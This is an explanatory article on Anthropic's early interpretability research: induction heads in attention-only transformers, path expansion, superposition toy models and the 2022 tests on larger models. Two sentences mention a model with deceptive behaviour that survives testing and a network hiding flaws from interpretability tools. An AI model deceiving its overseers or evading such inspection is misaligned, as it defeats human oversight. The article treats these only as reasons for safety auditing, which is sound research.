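# Why Anthropic's early interpretability results came from tiny networks, and what that says about a frontier lab's advantage

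## Toy networks, small language models and frontier models

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computations a trained neural network performs by studying its weights and activations. Researchers compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Several of the field's best-known results on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, come from papers that Anthropic published between December 2021 and October 2023.

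Those papers seem at odds with Anthropic's account of why it exists. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need for safety research on "frontier" systems, the most capable models of the day, as a major reason for founding the company. A footnote adds that interpretability work requires models developed in-house, since access through a public interface is not enough. Yet the networks in the first landmark paper had at most two layers. GPT-3, the large language model that members of Anthropic's founding team had trained before they started the company, has 96 layers and more than 173 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Another of the early papers includes networks with only four parameters. If networks that small were enough, it is not obvious how being a frontier lab helped.

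### From a sentence to a prediction

All a language model does is assign a probability to every possible next piece of a given text. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI*, an account of the Anthropic work for general readers, gives the example "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor", which most people would continue with "Smith".

The pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The same word can split differently depending on its position. "Ralph" with a space in front of it is a single token, but at the start of a paragraph it splits into "R" and "alph". Treating each word as one token does no harm here.

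The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (a list of numbers, 768 in the typical 2021 model) fixed by training. So at the second "Doctor", the model starts with the vector for "Doctor" and no information about Smith. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position that every later layer reads from and adds to.

A standard transformer layer contains two blocks, an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention block has several heads, typically 12 in the 2021 models, that work in parallel to move information between positions. At the second "Doctor", a head can put most of its attention on "Smith" and add a vector to the residual stream that makes "Smith" more likely to come next. The MLP layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes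 it through a non-linear function and writes the result back. The early papers made the least progress on MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

After the last layer, an output matrix called the unembedding converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A transformer with no layers is the embedding matrix followed by the unembedding matrix. It can only reflect which words tend to follow "Doctor" in general, regardless of the rest of the sentence. A model with one layer of attention heads can produce "Smith", because a head can learn that common surnames often follow "Doctor" and copy one from earlier in the text. If the name is changed to the invented "Gigamuru", the one-layer model fails because it has learned no associations for that word. A two-layer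 model can succeed by using two heads in sequence, the second of which is called an induction head.

Loss measures how bad a prediction was. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "Smith" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and a model that gave equal probability to 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers in its matrices, to lower the average loss over a large amount of text.

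Anyone can estimate the parameter counts of the 2021 models from their published dimensions. An attention layer with 12 heads of 64 dimensions has four matrices of 768 by 768, or about 2.4 million parameters, and two layers have about 4.7 million. The embedding and unembedding add about 77 million more, bringing the whole model to around 80 million parameters, which take up about a third of a gigabyte. The paper's one wider example, with 32 heads of 128 dimensions, would have roughly half a billion parameters. A single graphics processor can easily hold either model.

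A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this word is a surname". Researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space. They use the term constantly but haven't settled on a definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three: any function of the input, any property that humans find intelligible, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They use the last, which they admit is slightly circular.

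Most neurons do not stand for a single feature. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A circuit, such as the two heads that handle "Gigamuru", is a group of features or components, with the weights that connect them, that carries out an identifiable computation.

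### What "toy" can mean

Researchers call networks "toy" that have little in common except their small size, and how much a result can prove depends on the kind of network studied.

A synthetic toy model never meets a sentence. Its training data are artificial, built to show one phenomenon. In the 2022 superposition paper the input is a list of numbers, each standing for a feature and most of them zero. The network squeezes the list into a shorter one and then tries to rebuild the original:

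x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the input, W is the matrix that compresses it, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, W has ten entries and b has five, so the network has fifteen parameters. The experimenter chose the features and so knows the right answer, which is why *Toy Models of Superposition* still supplies a test case for new methods. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) applies its technique to this same network, where the correct decomposition should have one component for each column of W. But because the data is invented, the network's behaviour may be specific to that data. Elhage and colleagues write that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

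A small language model has few layers too, but it learns from real text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, trained models of one to six layers on about 10 billion tokens of web pages, books and code. Training to predict human text was enough to produce any mechanism that researchers find in these models, so such a mechanism is a better candidate for something that large models also contain. It is still only a candidate, because a bigger network has more heads and so has room for mechanisms that don't fit in a small one.

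The 2021 networks fall between toy networks and small language models. They learned from real text, but their architecture is artificial. The researchers removed the MLP layers, leaving attention-only transformers that the paper calls "toy transformers". For the question of what carries over to large models, they belong with the small language models, although they lack most of what makes up a normal transformer.

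Synthetic toys differ from small language models in their training data, but the same phenomenon can appear in both. Researchers first found induction heads in networks trained on text. Theorists have since studied how these heads form under various assumptions about architecture and data distribution, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) cites six such studies from 2024 alone.

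A production model is one that a company offers to users. It is also a frontier model if it is among the most capable at the time. Some research models are too large to count as small language models but never become products. One example is the largest transformer in the 2022 induction-head paper, which had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. It came from a family that Anthropic used for several projects and that the paper calls "full-scale". It was still well below frontier size, since GPT-3, then almost two years old, had more than ten times as many parameters.

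The last early result in the series used dictionary learning, which splits a layer's activations into a much longer list of features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features. In May 2024 Anthropic reported the same kind of analysis on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model whose parameter count it has not published.

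| Date | Result | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Induction heads found in attention-only transformers (Elhage and colleagues) | No layers, only embedding and unembedding | Two layers |
| March 2022 | Induction heads linked to in-context learning (Olsson and colleagues) | One layer, attention-only | 40 layers, 13 billion parameters |
| September 2022 | Superposition, the storage of more features than dimensions, shown in synthetic networks (Elhage and colleagues) | 2 features in 1 dimension | 400 features in 30 dimensions, in the experiments on geometry |
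| October 2023 | Features extracted by dictionary learning (Bricken and colleagues) | One layer, 512 MLP neurons | The same model |
| May 2024 | Dictionary learning on a production model | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Sonnet, size unpublished |

The table makes Anthropic's early use of tiny networks somewhat less puzzling, because work on larger models soon followed. The induction-head work was limited to tiny networks for less than three months. The two-layer paper is dated 22 December 2021, and the paper that reached 13 billion parameters is dated 8 March 2022. The second paper studies in-context learning, which is the improvement in a model's predictions as it has more preceding text to draw on. It covers 34 transformers, six of which belong to the full-scale family. Dictionary learning went from a one-layer model to a production model in about seven months. So it is fair to say that Anthropic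 found its mechanisms in very small networks, but it also looked in much larger ones.

### Where the programme came from

The people who started this work had first studied a working image-recognition network, InceptionV1, rather than a toy one. Chris Olah, who led the 2021 project, co-wrote the Circuits thread, a series of articles about InceptionV1 that the online journal *Distill* began publishing in 2020, before Anthropic existed. The Circuits researchers identified neurons that respond to recognisable things, such as curves at a particular angle, and then read the weights between neurons to see how the network built one detector out of others.

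The same approach did not work on language models. Attention heads have no close counterpart in a vision network like InceptionV1, so the group needed new mathematics to study them. The neurons in MLP layers, which seem the natural place to repeat the vision work, proved very hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues report much less success there in the 2021 paper, call this a major weakness, and leave MLP layers out of most of the analysis. They also say that, because modern language models are so complex, they found it most fruitful to start with the simplest ones and work upwards. The group therefore studied small networks partly as a research strategy and partly because it had fallen back to the part of the problem where it could make progress. Neither reason has much to do with how large a model Anthropic could train.

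### Discovery, confirmation and application

"Advantage" can mean several things here, and a lab may have one of them without the others.

If an outsider with one processor could have trained the same two-layer network and seen the same attention heads, the lab's large models didn't make it better placed to discover new mechanisms, though its staff and software may have. The size of the published networks doesn't settle this, because the idea of what to look for may have come from work on larger models. Elhage and colleagues note that experiments on large models informed their framework, even though the examples in the paper are small. The superposition project also grew out of an interest in the neurons of larger models.

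Confirmation means checking that a mechanism found in a small network also exists in a large one and does the same job there. This requires the large model's weights, and preferably snapshots saved during training. The lab that trained the model has both. Outsiders depend on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and are limited by how large and well documented those models are. Confirmation can also be partial. Connor Leahy, of the company Conjecture and the research group EleutherAI, told Quanta Magazine that the 2022 findings from toy models "translates to the larger models". Jacob Hilton of OpenAI was more careful, saying the paper did not claim to explain the whole mechanism of in-context learning, "only that the induction heads seem to be involved."

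Application means using interpretability on a model that people rely on, to learn something relevant to its safety. Anthropic hopes for something like a code review, an audit that would either identify unsafe aspects of a model or provide strong guarantees of its safety. It names deceptive behaviour that survives ordinary testing as one of the most valuable things to detect. When the weights are secret, only the developer and those it gives access can attempt such an audit, even if every technique was developed on a one-layer network that anyone could have trained.

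## How attention-only networks revealed the induction head

Chris Olah discovered induction heads while his group at Anthropic was trying to write a transformer as an equation that a person could read. Elhage and colleagues started with the smallest language models they could make and removed the MLP layers, which they had made little progress in understanding. Removing them also made it possible to multiply out the network like brackets in school algebra, because every step in an attention-only transformer is a matrix multiplication except the one that decides where each head attends. MLP layers prevent this because their neurons apply a non-linear function to their inputs.

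Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, said on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI risk research, that the point of the paper was to understand attention. He added that "MLPs are really hard".

The researchers made two smaller simplifications. They left out biases, the constant offsets that a layer adds, because a network without them can do the same job. They also ignored layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream each time a layer reads from it. The neighbouring matrices can absorb layer normalisation, except for a scale factor that varies between positions.

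### No layers: a table of word pairs

Write the current token as a vector t with 50,000 entries, all zero except for a one in that token's place. Multiplying t by the embedding matrix W_E picks out the token's vector, and multiplying the result by the unembedding matrix W_U gives the logits. A transformer with no layers is therefore

logits = W_U W_E t

The product W_U W_E is a table with a column for each possible current token and a row for each possible next token. The network predicts from the current token alone, so its predictions are best when the entries approximate the log-probability of each next token given the current one. Such a table is a bigram model. In Quanta Magazine's example, it would record that "grass" often follows "green".

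The table has 2.5 billion entries, but the two matrices behind it contain only about 77 million numbers, so the network stores a compressed approximation. This is why the researchers interpret the product and not the 768-number vectors in the middle. Nanda told AXRP that they look for parts of the network with a clear meaning, such as input tokens, attention patterns and output logits, and study the paths between them. He conceded that a network trying to defeat the tools could hide flaws in the compression, and that this method would miss them, but he didn't expect that to matter for the networks people were studying at the time.

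The same product appears in the equation for every larger transformer, as the path from a token's embedding to the output that bypasses every layer. There it tends to cover pairs that the rest of the network doesn't, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

### One layer: two tables for every head

An attention head uses separate matrices to determine where to attend and what to move. To determine where to attend, it multiplies the residual stream at the current position by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and the residual stream at the current position and every earlier one by W_K to get keys. The dot product of the query with each key is a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. To determine what to move, the head multiplies the residual stream at each of those positions by W_V and averages the results using the weights. It then multiplies the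 average by W_O and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

Attention uses queries and keys only in their dot product, so W_Q and W_K affect the network only through the product W_QK = W_QᵀW_K. Doubling one and halving the other would change nothing. Similarly, W_V and W_O always act one after the other, so they form a single matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V. Running a network with these combined matrices would be very inefficient, but they are easier to interpret.

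After one layer, the residual stream is the token's embedding plus the output of every head. Multiplying a sum by W_U is the same as multiplying each part and adding up the results, so the logits at position i are

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

Here A^h_ij is the weight that head h gives to position j when it attends from position i. Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because each term follows one path from an input token to the output. The first term is the bigram table again, and each head contributes one further term. The weights come from a product of the same kind. Before the softmax, the score between positions i and j is

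score_ij = t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E) t_j

Each head thus reduces to two 50,000-by-50,000 tables. The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives how strongly the head attends from any current token to any earlier one. The OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, gives how much attending to an earlier token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. The two are separate enough that one can record the attention weights in one run and hold them fixed in a second, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens.

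Reading the tables together gives patterns of three tokens, which the researchers call skip-trigrams: an earlier token, the current one and the predicted next one, with any amount of text between the first two. One of them makes "nes" more likely after "K" if "Israel" appeared earlier, because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Others reflect the way the vocabulary splits words. When "Ralph" is split into "R" and "alph", some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" that is a single token and predict "alph".

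Most heads devoted much of their capacity to copying, which means raising the probability of the token they attend to. To count the copying heads automatically, Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of each head's OV circuit, which is a matrix. An eigenvector here is a weighted group of tokens that the matrix maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is the multiple. A positive eigenvalue suggests copying, because it means that attending to the group makes the same group more likely to come next. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer network were copying, which agreed with what the researchers saw when they inspected the matrices. The measure isn't conclusive, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens less likely to repeat.

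The tables also revealed mistakes. Suppose one head helps to predict both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The QK circuit can make it attend to "keep" from "in" and from "at". The OV circuit, however, depends only on the token the head attends to, which is "keep" in both cases, so it has to raise "mind" and "bay" together. The head therefore also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. In symbols, with a for the earlier token, b for the current one and c for the next, a head can only represent functions of the form

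f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c)

and no factor contains both b and c. The researchers found many errors of this kind. They think the network probably gains more from the correct predictions than it loses on the wrong ones, but they did not measure the cost. It is still a good example of what reading weights can do, because the errors look senseless from outside and the equation explains them.

Skip-trigrams only approximate what a one-layer network does. The softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so a higher score for one token reduces the weight on the others. If "keep" has a score of 2 and the only other token has a score of 0, "keep" receives 88% of the weight. Adding a third token with a score of 5 cuts that share to about 5%. Because the effect of one token depends on which others are present, the network can compute functions that no sum of skip-trigrams can reproduce. Elhage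 and colleagues mention this dependence in a footnote, yet describe the network as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models. They are more careful when they compare their understanding of the network to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database, where the procedure is fully understood but the contents are too much for anyone to keep in mind.

### Two layers: heads that use other heads

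In a two-layer network, attention heads in the second layer can use what heads in the first layer have written, which the paper calls composition. Without composition, the second layer would only add more skip-trigrams. Composition can happen through any of the three matrices a head uses to read the residual stream.

Nanda illustrated all three kinds of composition on AXRP with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". A head at "of" should retrieve "Paris". With Q-composition, earlier parts of the network compute that the sentence needs a city, and this shapes the head's query. With K-composition, they mark "Tower" as part of a famous landmark in a European capital, and this shapes the key at that position. With V-composition, they store "is in Paris" at the same position, and the head moves that information instead of the word "Tower". A head can use all three at once.

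Q- and K-composition change where a head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves. V-composition in effect chains two heads into a new one. For example, if one head attends to the subject of a clause and another to the previous clause, the pair can attend to the subject of the previous clause. Elhage and colleagues call such pairs virtual attention heads.

Path expansion splits the logits of a two-layer network with 12 heads in each layer into 169 terms: the bigram table, 24 single heads and 144 virtual heads. The attention scores of each second-layer head expand into another 169, because the query and the key can each draw on the embedding or on any of the 12 first-layer heads. A person can check that many terms with a computer. At 12 heads per layer, an attention-only network with GPT-3's 96 layers would have 13⁹⁶ paths to its output, a number with 107 digits. Nanda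 calls the full expansion a "godawful combinatorial explosion" and agrees that nobody should try to interpret it in a big network. In the small network, the researchers could consider every term before deciding which ones to ignore.

To find out which heads work together, "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" multiplied each second-layer head's read matrix by each first-layer head's write matrix. If the later head ignores the directions in which the earlier one writes, the product is small relative to its factors. The paper subtracted the relative size expected for random matrices and diagrammed what remained. The only connections that stood out were K-composition, in which a later head computes its keys partly from an earlier head's output. They linked several second-layer heads, which were the induction heads, to the same first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous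 token.

### The circuit, position by position

Suppose a network reads "Doctor Gigamuru went to the store because Doctor", where the surname is invented and each word is one token. The text has the form [A][B] … [A], where A is "Doctor" and B is "Gigamuru", and the network should predict B next. A special token at position 0 marks the start of the text.

At every position, the first-layer head, called a previous-token head, attends to the token one place back and writes that token's identity into the residual stream.

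| Position | Token | Previous token, written by the first-layer head | Match with a query for "Doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctor | start of text | no |
| 2 | Gigamuru | Doctor | yes |
| 3 | went | Gigamuru | no |
| 4 | to | went | no |
| 5 | the | to | no |
| 6 | store | the | no |
| 7 | because | store | no |
| 8 | Doctor | because | no |

Position 2 now holds information about both its own token, "Gigamuru", and the token before it, "Doctor". The two need not interfere with each other. A head writes to at most 64 of the 768 dimensions, so the network can keep the previous token in a part of the residual stream that other information barely uses.

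In the second layer, the induction head at position 8 forms its query from the current token, "Doctor". It forms its keys from the part of the residual stream where the first head wrote, so each position's key represents the preceding token. Only the key at position 2 matches. With invented scores of 8 for the match and 0 for every other position, the softmax gives position 2 about 99.7% of the weight. The OV circuit then copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of "Gigamuru".

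In the equation, the matching step is one term of the second-layer QK circuit:

score = tᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV′ W_E) s

Here t is the current token, s is the token just before the candidate position, and W_OV′ belongs to the previous-token head. The matrix in brackets is another token-by-token table. If the entries that pair each token with itself are large, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. The copying step is W_U W_OV W_E, as in the one-layer network. An induction head needs one table that matches tokens and another that copies them, and researchers can compute both from the weights without running the network on any text.

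When the current token has not appeared before, the induction head attends to the start token and adds almost nothing. When the token has appeared before, the head works regardless of what the words mean, so it can handle even an invented surname.

### Why one layer is not enough

A head in a one-layer network could attend from the second "Doctor" to the first, since the tokens match, but nothing at the first "Doctor" indicates what comes after it. The head would have to attend to "Gigamuru" instead, whose key depends only on the word and its position. That key would be the same if the text had begun "Nurse Gigamuru". An earlier layer would have to add the information that "Doctor" came just before.

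This argument leaves open whether a single very wide layer with many heads could do the task another way. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that any such layer must be very large. In their version of the task, the network must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token, or a blank if there is none. A one-layer transformer can do this only if h × m × p grows at least in proportion to the length of the text, where h is the number of heads, m the embedding dimension and p the number of bits of precision.

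The proof turns the network into a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob has a position from 1 to k. Alice sends one message, and Bob must then name the bit at that position. Alice doesn't know Bob's position, so a method that always works needs a message of at least k bits.

Now suppose Alice and Bob share a one-layer transformer that solves the induction task. They build a sequence that alternates between Bob's tokens and Alice's bits. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants, a zero before each of the others, and another question mark at the end. The correct output after the final question mark is whatever followed the earlier one, which is the bit Bob needs. Each head outputs a weighted average over all the tokens, so Bob can compute it by combining the average and total weight of Alice's tokens with those of his own. For each head, Alice needs to send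 only the m numbers in her average and one total weight, at about p bits each, so her whole message is roughly h × m × p bits. That must be at least k, which is about half the length of the sequence.

A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding dimension, and precision that grows only as the logarithm of n. The proof of the limit on one-layer transformers allows any embedding, query, key, value and read-out functions, so adding an MLP layer after the single attention layer would not remove the limit.

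The theorem is about long texts, though, and doesn't alone explain the 2021 results. The networks in the 2021 paper had 12 heads, 768 dimensions and a context of 2,048 tokens. At 16 bits of precision, h × m × p is about 147,000, or 72 times the context length, so the bound does not rule out a one-layer solution at that size. The simpler argument about keys, together with the results of training, is better evidence here. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Alberto Bietti and others, who found it hard to train one-layer transformers on a version of the task but succeeded with two layers.

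*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLPs are enough for the basic induction circuit. In that construction, the first layer needs only relative position, and the second needs only to match content. Elhage and colleagues had found the same division of labour in a trained network. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformers, includes the induction head as an example of a construction that takes more than one layer.

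A harder version of the task repeats the lookup. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky use the string "baebcabebdea". The last letter is "a", and the most recent earlier "a" was followed by "b", so the ordinary task has the answer "b". Their two-hop task then finds the most recent "b" before that one, which was followed by "c", so the answer is "c". Another version matches the last k tokens instead of one, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can do this for any k.

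### Testing the explanation

Elhage and colleagues illustrate the behaviour with attention patterns on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. Names such as "Dursley" break into several tokens, and when a name came up again, the heads attended to the earlier copy of the token that was about to follow. One familiar paragraph is weak evidence, so the researchers also ran a harder test. They drew tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times, so that knowing which words usually go together would not help. The heads still attended from each repeated token to the one that had followed its earlier copy.

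This test shows what the heads do, but other circuits could produce the same behaviour. One alternative is possible in transformers that add a vector for each position to the residual stream, as OpenAI's GPT-2 does. A first-layer head can attend from the second "Doctor" to the first and copy its position, 1. A second-layer head can then shift that position by one and use the result as a query for position 2. If the position vectors are made of sine waves, the shift is a fixed rotation, which a matrix can perform. This mechanism relies on Q-composition, since the copied position shapes the query. The 2021 networks could not use it because they added position information only when computing queries and keys, not to the residual stream.

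The difference between behaviour and mechanism has since caused some confusion. The usual definition, given in Demidov and Goswami's course notes *Induction* (2024), is that on repeated random text, an induction head attends to tokens that came after an earlier copy of the current one and raises the probability of the token it attends to. *Some common confusion about induction heads* separates this behavioural definition from the mechanistic one and points out that the two-head circuit is only the minimal way to produce the behaviour. Finding heads that behave this way in another network therefore doesn't establish that the network uses the circuit from 2021.

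Elhage and colleagues checked the weights of their own network. If the explanation is right, the matching table and the copying table should both have mostly positive eigenvalues. When the researchers plotted every head by these two measures, all the induction heads fell in the corner where both were high. They had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, but that doesn't make the test circular. A strong connection can have eigenvalues of either sign, and the selection didn't favour positive ones or heads that copy.

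They also tested whether they had been right to ignore the 144 virtual heads, which might have mattered together even if each was weak. Virtual heads exist only in the expanded equation, so the researchers couldn't simply switch one off. Instead they ran the network several times with the attention weights fixed at their normal values:

1. In the first run, they recorded the attention weights.
2. In the second, they saved each head's output but added zeros to the residual stream in its place. The loss was then that of the bigram table alone.
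3. In the third, they replaced each head's output with the one saved in the second run. Each head now contributed what it would have contributed by reading the embeddings directly, with no V-composition.

The difference in loss between successive runs measures how much each kind of path reduces the loss. Single heads, especially those in the second layer, accounted for most of the improvement, and virtual heads added little. Because the attention weights stayed fixed, this comparison does not measure the effect of Q- or K-composition, which act through those weights.

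### The corrected diagram

Anthropic later found that the diagram of connections between heads was wrong because of a bug in the library the researchers had written to handle their enormous matrices.

The library used shortcuts to avoid computing with 50,000-by-50,000 tables. It could find the non-zero eigenvalues from a 64-by-64 matrix by reordering the factors, because the products AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues. But the library also reordered the factors to compute the Frobenius norm, the measure of size behind the diagram. This is invalid, because AB can be zero when BA is not.

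The faulty calculation accidentally measured how much a later head builds its query from the same directions that an earlier head wrote to. An induction head and its previous-token head score very high on that measure, while most other connections nearly disappear. The corrected diagram shows that the link with the previous-token head is as important as before, but with more composition around it. Two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

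The circuit therefore holds up, but Nanda told AXRP in early 2023 that the paper's claim that small two-layer networks use only K-composition was "probably just wrong". He based this on work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which had tested its own two-layer attention-only network. When its researchers restricted the induction heads to matching a single token, the heads performed much worse than when they could use several nearby tokens.

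More context helps the network predict the next word. Nanda gives the example of a headline, "Red cat found in Berkeley", that appears again above the article. At the second "in", an earlier "in" alone is little reason to predict "Berkeley", since the word is so common, but an earlier "Red cat found in" is a strong one. To use the longer match, the network has to collect the preceding words at the current position, which is Q-composition, as well as at the earlier one. Nanda hadn't checked Redwood's results himself, and the two groups studied different networks. He still considers the simple circuit correct and important, though not a full account of what the heads do. The 2021 paper had already reported that other two-layer networks develop heads that attend further back.

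### What the small network left out

Because the network had only two attention layers and no MLP layers, the researchers could state an algorithm, derive what the weights should look like, and check the actual weights against that prediction. They went back and forth between the network's behaviour and its equations, whose terms they could list in full. This work did not require a large model, and more layers would have made it impossible to list every term.

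Attention-only networks leave out everything that passes through an MLP layer. Only a third of a standard transformer's parameters are outside its MLP layers, and Elhage and colleagues warn that attention-only methods explain even less of the model than that, because many attention heads read from MLP layers or write to them. In Nanda's Eiffel Tower example, the model would probably need MLP layers to recognise the landmark.

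Some of the mathematics still works when a model has an MLP layer. In a one-layer transformer, researchers can still expand the input to each neuron into a direct path and a term for every attention head, and each neuron has a simple linear effect on the logits. But they also have to work out what each neuron represents. The researchers found this very hard, except for some neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. In deeper networks, they would also have to explain how one MLP layer affects the next.

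Attention is also harder to interpret in larger models. The 2021 method treats each head as a natural unit with its own job. In a 2025 update from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report significant evidence of attention superposition in real language models, meaning that the units of attention worth interpreting do not correspond to individual heads. They describe the work as preliminary and ask readers to treat it like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

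Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that large models also form many induction heads, and that the basic building block of these heads is again K-composition with a previous-token head. They gave no evidence for this in that paper, leaving it for their 2022 study of larger models.

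## Testing induction heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters

The circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 lets a small network repeat text it has already seen. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might cause most in-context learning in transformers of any size. If they were right, one of the most useful abilities of large language models would come from a mechanism that researchers can analyze piece by piece in a two-layer network.

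"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents indirect evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning in large models. Researchers could not test this by reading the weights, because a deep model with MLP layers has no expansion short enough to check term by term. Instead, they watched models during training, changed the architecture and removed heads. The paper compares this approach to neuroscience, where researchers learn what a part of the brain does from its development and from patients who have injured it.

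The researchers trained each of the study's 34 transformers once. Twelve are small models with one to six layers, half of which have no MLP layers. The researchers also trained these designs on books alone, to see whether the training data mattered, and trained a few models with a modified attention mechanism. The six full-scale models range from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, not counting embeddings.

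### What the study measured

"In-context learning" has two meanings, and much of the later dispute comes from the difference between them. In few-shot learning, the prompt contains several worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model has to do the next one. The other meaning is broader: a model predicts text better as it gets further into it. Olsson and colleagues chose the broader meaning because it does not depend on anyone's selection of tasks, and reduced it to one number:

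in-context learning score = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

They averaged this over 10,000 texts of 512 tokens each. (They subtract in the opposite order, so their scores are negative.) The score is measured in nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms. A score of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but the main results look much the same with others. The researchers acknowledged that the score cannot isolate any specific behaviour.

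*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random text, because the definition had to work in large models. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

The prefix-matching score is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the right token. In small attention-only models, both measures agreed well with analysis of the weights. The researchers had no such check for the larger models, so "induction head" describes only a head's behaviour in those models.

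### The phase change

The in-context learning score jumps early in training. It is below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens, reaches roughly 0.4 by about 5 billion, and then stays there. For the large models, this rise takes up perhaps 1–2% of training.

Induction heads form in the same window, and the loss curve has a bump there, where the loss falls more steeply than it did just before. Everywhere else the curve only flattens. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most new abilities, such as arithmetic, affect too little of that text to change the average noticeably, so a visible bump means that something widespread has changed. Olsson and colleagues call the whole transition a phase change.

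One-layer models never form induction heads, their score stays low, and their loss curve has no bump. The other small models follow the one-layer loss curve until the phase change and then drop below it.

The model's predictions of individual tokens change as induction heads would make them change. In the opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, the model gets much better at predicting "leys", the end of "The Dursleys", because the name has already appeared. It gets worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

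The exact timing of the phase change is uncertain. The study's main text places it between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, but the description of the small models places it at about 1 to 3 billion. The difference matters a little because the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens. If the earlier range is right, that rise ended during the phase change. The rise is unlikely to be the cause, though, since the one-layer models had no bump.

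A more serious problem is that induction heads and in-context learning could appear together without one causing the other. Models may first learn to make heads in different layers work together at this point in training. Induction heads need that ability, but so would many other mechanisms, and some of those might be responsible for the in-context learning. There is also less evidence about timing for large models. The researchers had 200 snapshots of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale one, with the number of training steps doubling between snapshots. For the four smaller full-scale models, that puts snapshots at about 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens, so only one falls within the window from 2.5 to 5 billion.

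### Smeared keys

To get beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues made induction heads easier to form and checked whether in-context learning came earlier too. Normally an earlier head has to put the previous token into an induction head's keys. The researchers built that step into the attention mechanism. They replaced each head's key at position j with a mixture of the keys at positions j and j − 1:

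k̃_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Here α is a number that each head learns in training, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is close to 0, each position has almost exactly the key of the token before it. In "Doctor Gigamuru went to the store because Doctor", the key at "Gigamuru" is then nearly the key for "Doctor", so a single head can attend from the second "Doctor" to "Gigamuru" and copy the surname.

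With these "smeared keys", one-layer models went through the phase change and gained the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack. Two-layer models went through it earlier than ordinary two-layer models do. If induction had been only one of several major mechanisms, part of the improvement should still have come at the original time.

This result also counts against the idea that the real cause is layers learning to work together, since a one-layer model has no second layer. But the researchers report smeared-key results only for one- and two-layer models. They conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large rise in the score, and accept that bigger models may have other mechanisms.

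### Removing heads

Olsson and colleagues regard ablation as by far their strongest evidence. They ablated one head at a time, setting its output to zero, and measured how the loss changed. As in the 2021 tests, they held the attention patterns fixed, which leaves out a head's influence on where later heads attend.

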